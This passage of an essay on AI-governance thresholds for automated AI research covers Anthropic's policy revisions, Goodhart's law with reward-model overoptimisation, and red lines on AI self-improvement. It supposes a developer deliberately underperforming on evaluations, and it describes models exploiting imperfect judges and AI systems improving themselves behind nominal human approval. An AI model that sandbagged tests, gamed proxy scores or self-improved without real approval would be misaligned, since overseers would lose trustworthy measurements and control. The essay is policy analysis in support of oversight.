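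Outsiders could hardly have caught the problem without help. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. According to wunan, one system card reported that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. A test can't rule out a dangerous ability once models score near the top, so the decision then depends on judgement and surveys.

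Companies can also change the rule. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI safety level by the time a model reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 triggered third-level protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped the promise. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had already changed how the levels worked, and that its policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. But the policy did not include the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised.

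The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that such promises made little sense for one company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". His argument has some merit, since a pause by the most careful developer could put less careful ones in the lead. But the same reasoning applies at every threshold, and most strongly when a company is about to cross one.

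thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the new version is a plan and not a set of commitments. Anthropic undertakes to publish a risk report every three to six months, keep a public roadmap of safety goals, and let its senior leaders and board veto big advances. It can change any of this at any time, so the policy works only if people trust the company.

Financial incentives make that harder. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained rivals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the business plan as depending on recursive improvement, which the company calls "closing the loop". So Anthropic has reason to tell investors that its research is accelerating and to tell safety reviewers that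 it has not accelerated too much. It may not act on either incentive, but readers should know whether a given figure was meant for investors or for safety reviewers.

### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975, observing that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments try to use them for control.

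Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large AI model as a stand-in for human judges. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, then used the smaller models' scores to select a language model's answers or to train the language model. Both sets of scores rose at first. With further optimisation, the smaller models' scores kept rising while the large model's scores fell.

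When the researchers simply picked the best of many answers, the original judge's score followed this formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit, and β is how quickly the imperfect judge's errors reduce that benefit. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls back to zero when d reaches 10. Anyone who watched only the imitation's score would see improvement the whole way.

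A similar problem can affect a threshold for AI research, even if nobody cheats. If a developer trains models on tasks like the NanoGPT test, the models may get much better at that test than at research in general, and the company would rate them too high. A developer that wants to avoid a High rating could give the model less time or weaker instructions, then accurately report the low score. Hidden and changing tests reduce the first problem. Addressing the second requires an outsider with enough access to repeat the test properly.

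A threshold based on outcomes is harder to game than one based on a few tests, because a year of progress is hard to fake. But AECI, the index behind METR's estimate, is calculated from benchmark scores. If Anthropic's obligations depended on AECI, the choice of which benchmarks to include would have large financial consequences.

### Red lines

Red lines, unlike company policies, are meant to apply to everyone. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed several at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. The IDAIS-Beijing statement includes a red line that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". This also covers an AI system creating new systems with similar or greater abilities.

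This red line concerns human control, while Anthropic's threshold concerns speed, so a company can cross one without the other. People at Anthropic still approve and lead the research, so it doesn't cross the red line even at twice the old pace. If AI did all the research and an employee clicked "approve" before each training run, the company might satisfy the red line's wording but defeat its purpose. The requirement for human "assistance" helps a little, but it doesn't specify how much is enough.

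"Improve" is just as hard to define. Weco's AIDE² rewrote the code around a language model but left the model unchanged, so a regulator would have to decide whether the system had improved itself. A new model may also be better at mathematics but worse at writing than the one that helped make it, so whether it has "greater abilities" depends on which tests count.

A narrower definition could cover only large training runs that an AI system starts without a person's specific permission. That would be easier to apply, but it would leave out improvements that don't need a large run.

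The same trade-off arises in verification, which one of Field's interviewees called a nightmare. A big training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors with access to a data centre could probably find it and ask who approved it. No inspector could notice every run as small as autoresearch's, but a method an agent discovers in one might later improve a much larger model. The signatories in Beijing wanted to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. Inspectors would then not need to find every violation, but they would still have to judge whether a developer's evidence was good enough.

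### Fixed lines or mandatory reports

The best argument for a fixed line is that people draw it before they know who will cross it and what will be lost by stopping. If someone moves it later, others can tell. Because Anthropic's 2023 promise was specific, Obsolete could show that the company had changed it. "Two years in one" likewise gave METR and Rodriguez a definite claim to test and made it harder for Anthropic to avoid the question.

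Companies can easily redraw voluntary red lines, though, and may be most tempted to remove the clearest ones. A red line set in law would be harder to change, but that helps only if the law names the right measure. AI systems can saturate a difficult test of AI research faster than most legislatures can amend a statute.

Mandatory reporting does not require anyone to choose the right threshold in advance. A government could require every frontier company to report its pace of progress, the share of research computing power that AI directs, and the results of controlled trials of uplift. Readers could then apply their own thresholds and watch the trend. For instance, Anthropic's published estimates of its acceleration rose from at least 1.5x to 1.7x during the autumn, before METR estimated 1.9x. Regulators could also replace a measure that was no longer informative without reopening the debate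 about where danger begins.

Reports have to be frequent to be useful. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.8-fold between reports six months apart. Reports also have to include evidence that someone can check. METR found such evidence lacking in Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic redacted most of it from METR's own report in November. A report doesn't by itself require anyone to act, so a government could learn that AI was doing nearly all of a company's research and still do nothing.

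A low fixed line could instead trigger an outside audit, and regulators would decide on a halt after the auditors report. METR's assessment took about two and a half people 11 weeks, which costs far less than stopping a frontier company's training. Because a false alarm would cost so little, regulators could set the line well below the level they fear and accept an imprecise definition. But development would continue during the audit. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic made as much progress during those 11 weeks as it would have made in about 22 weeks at its earlier pace.
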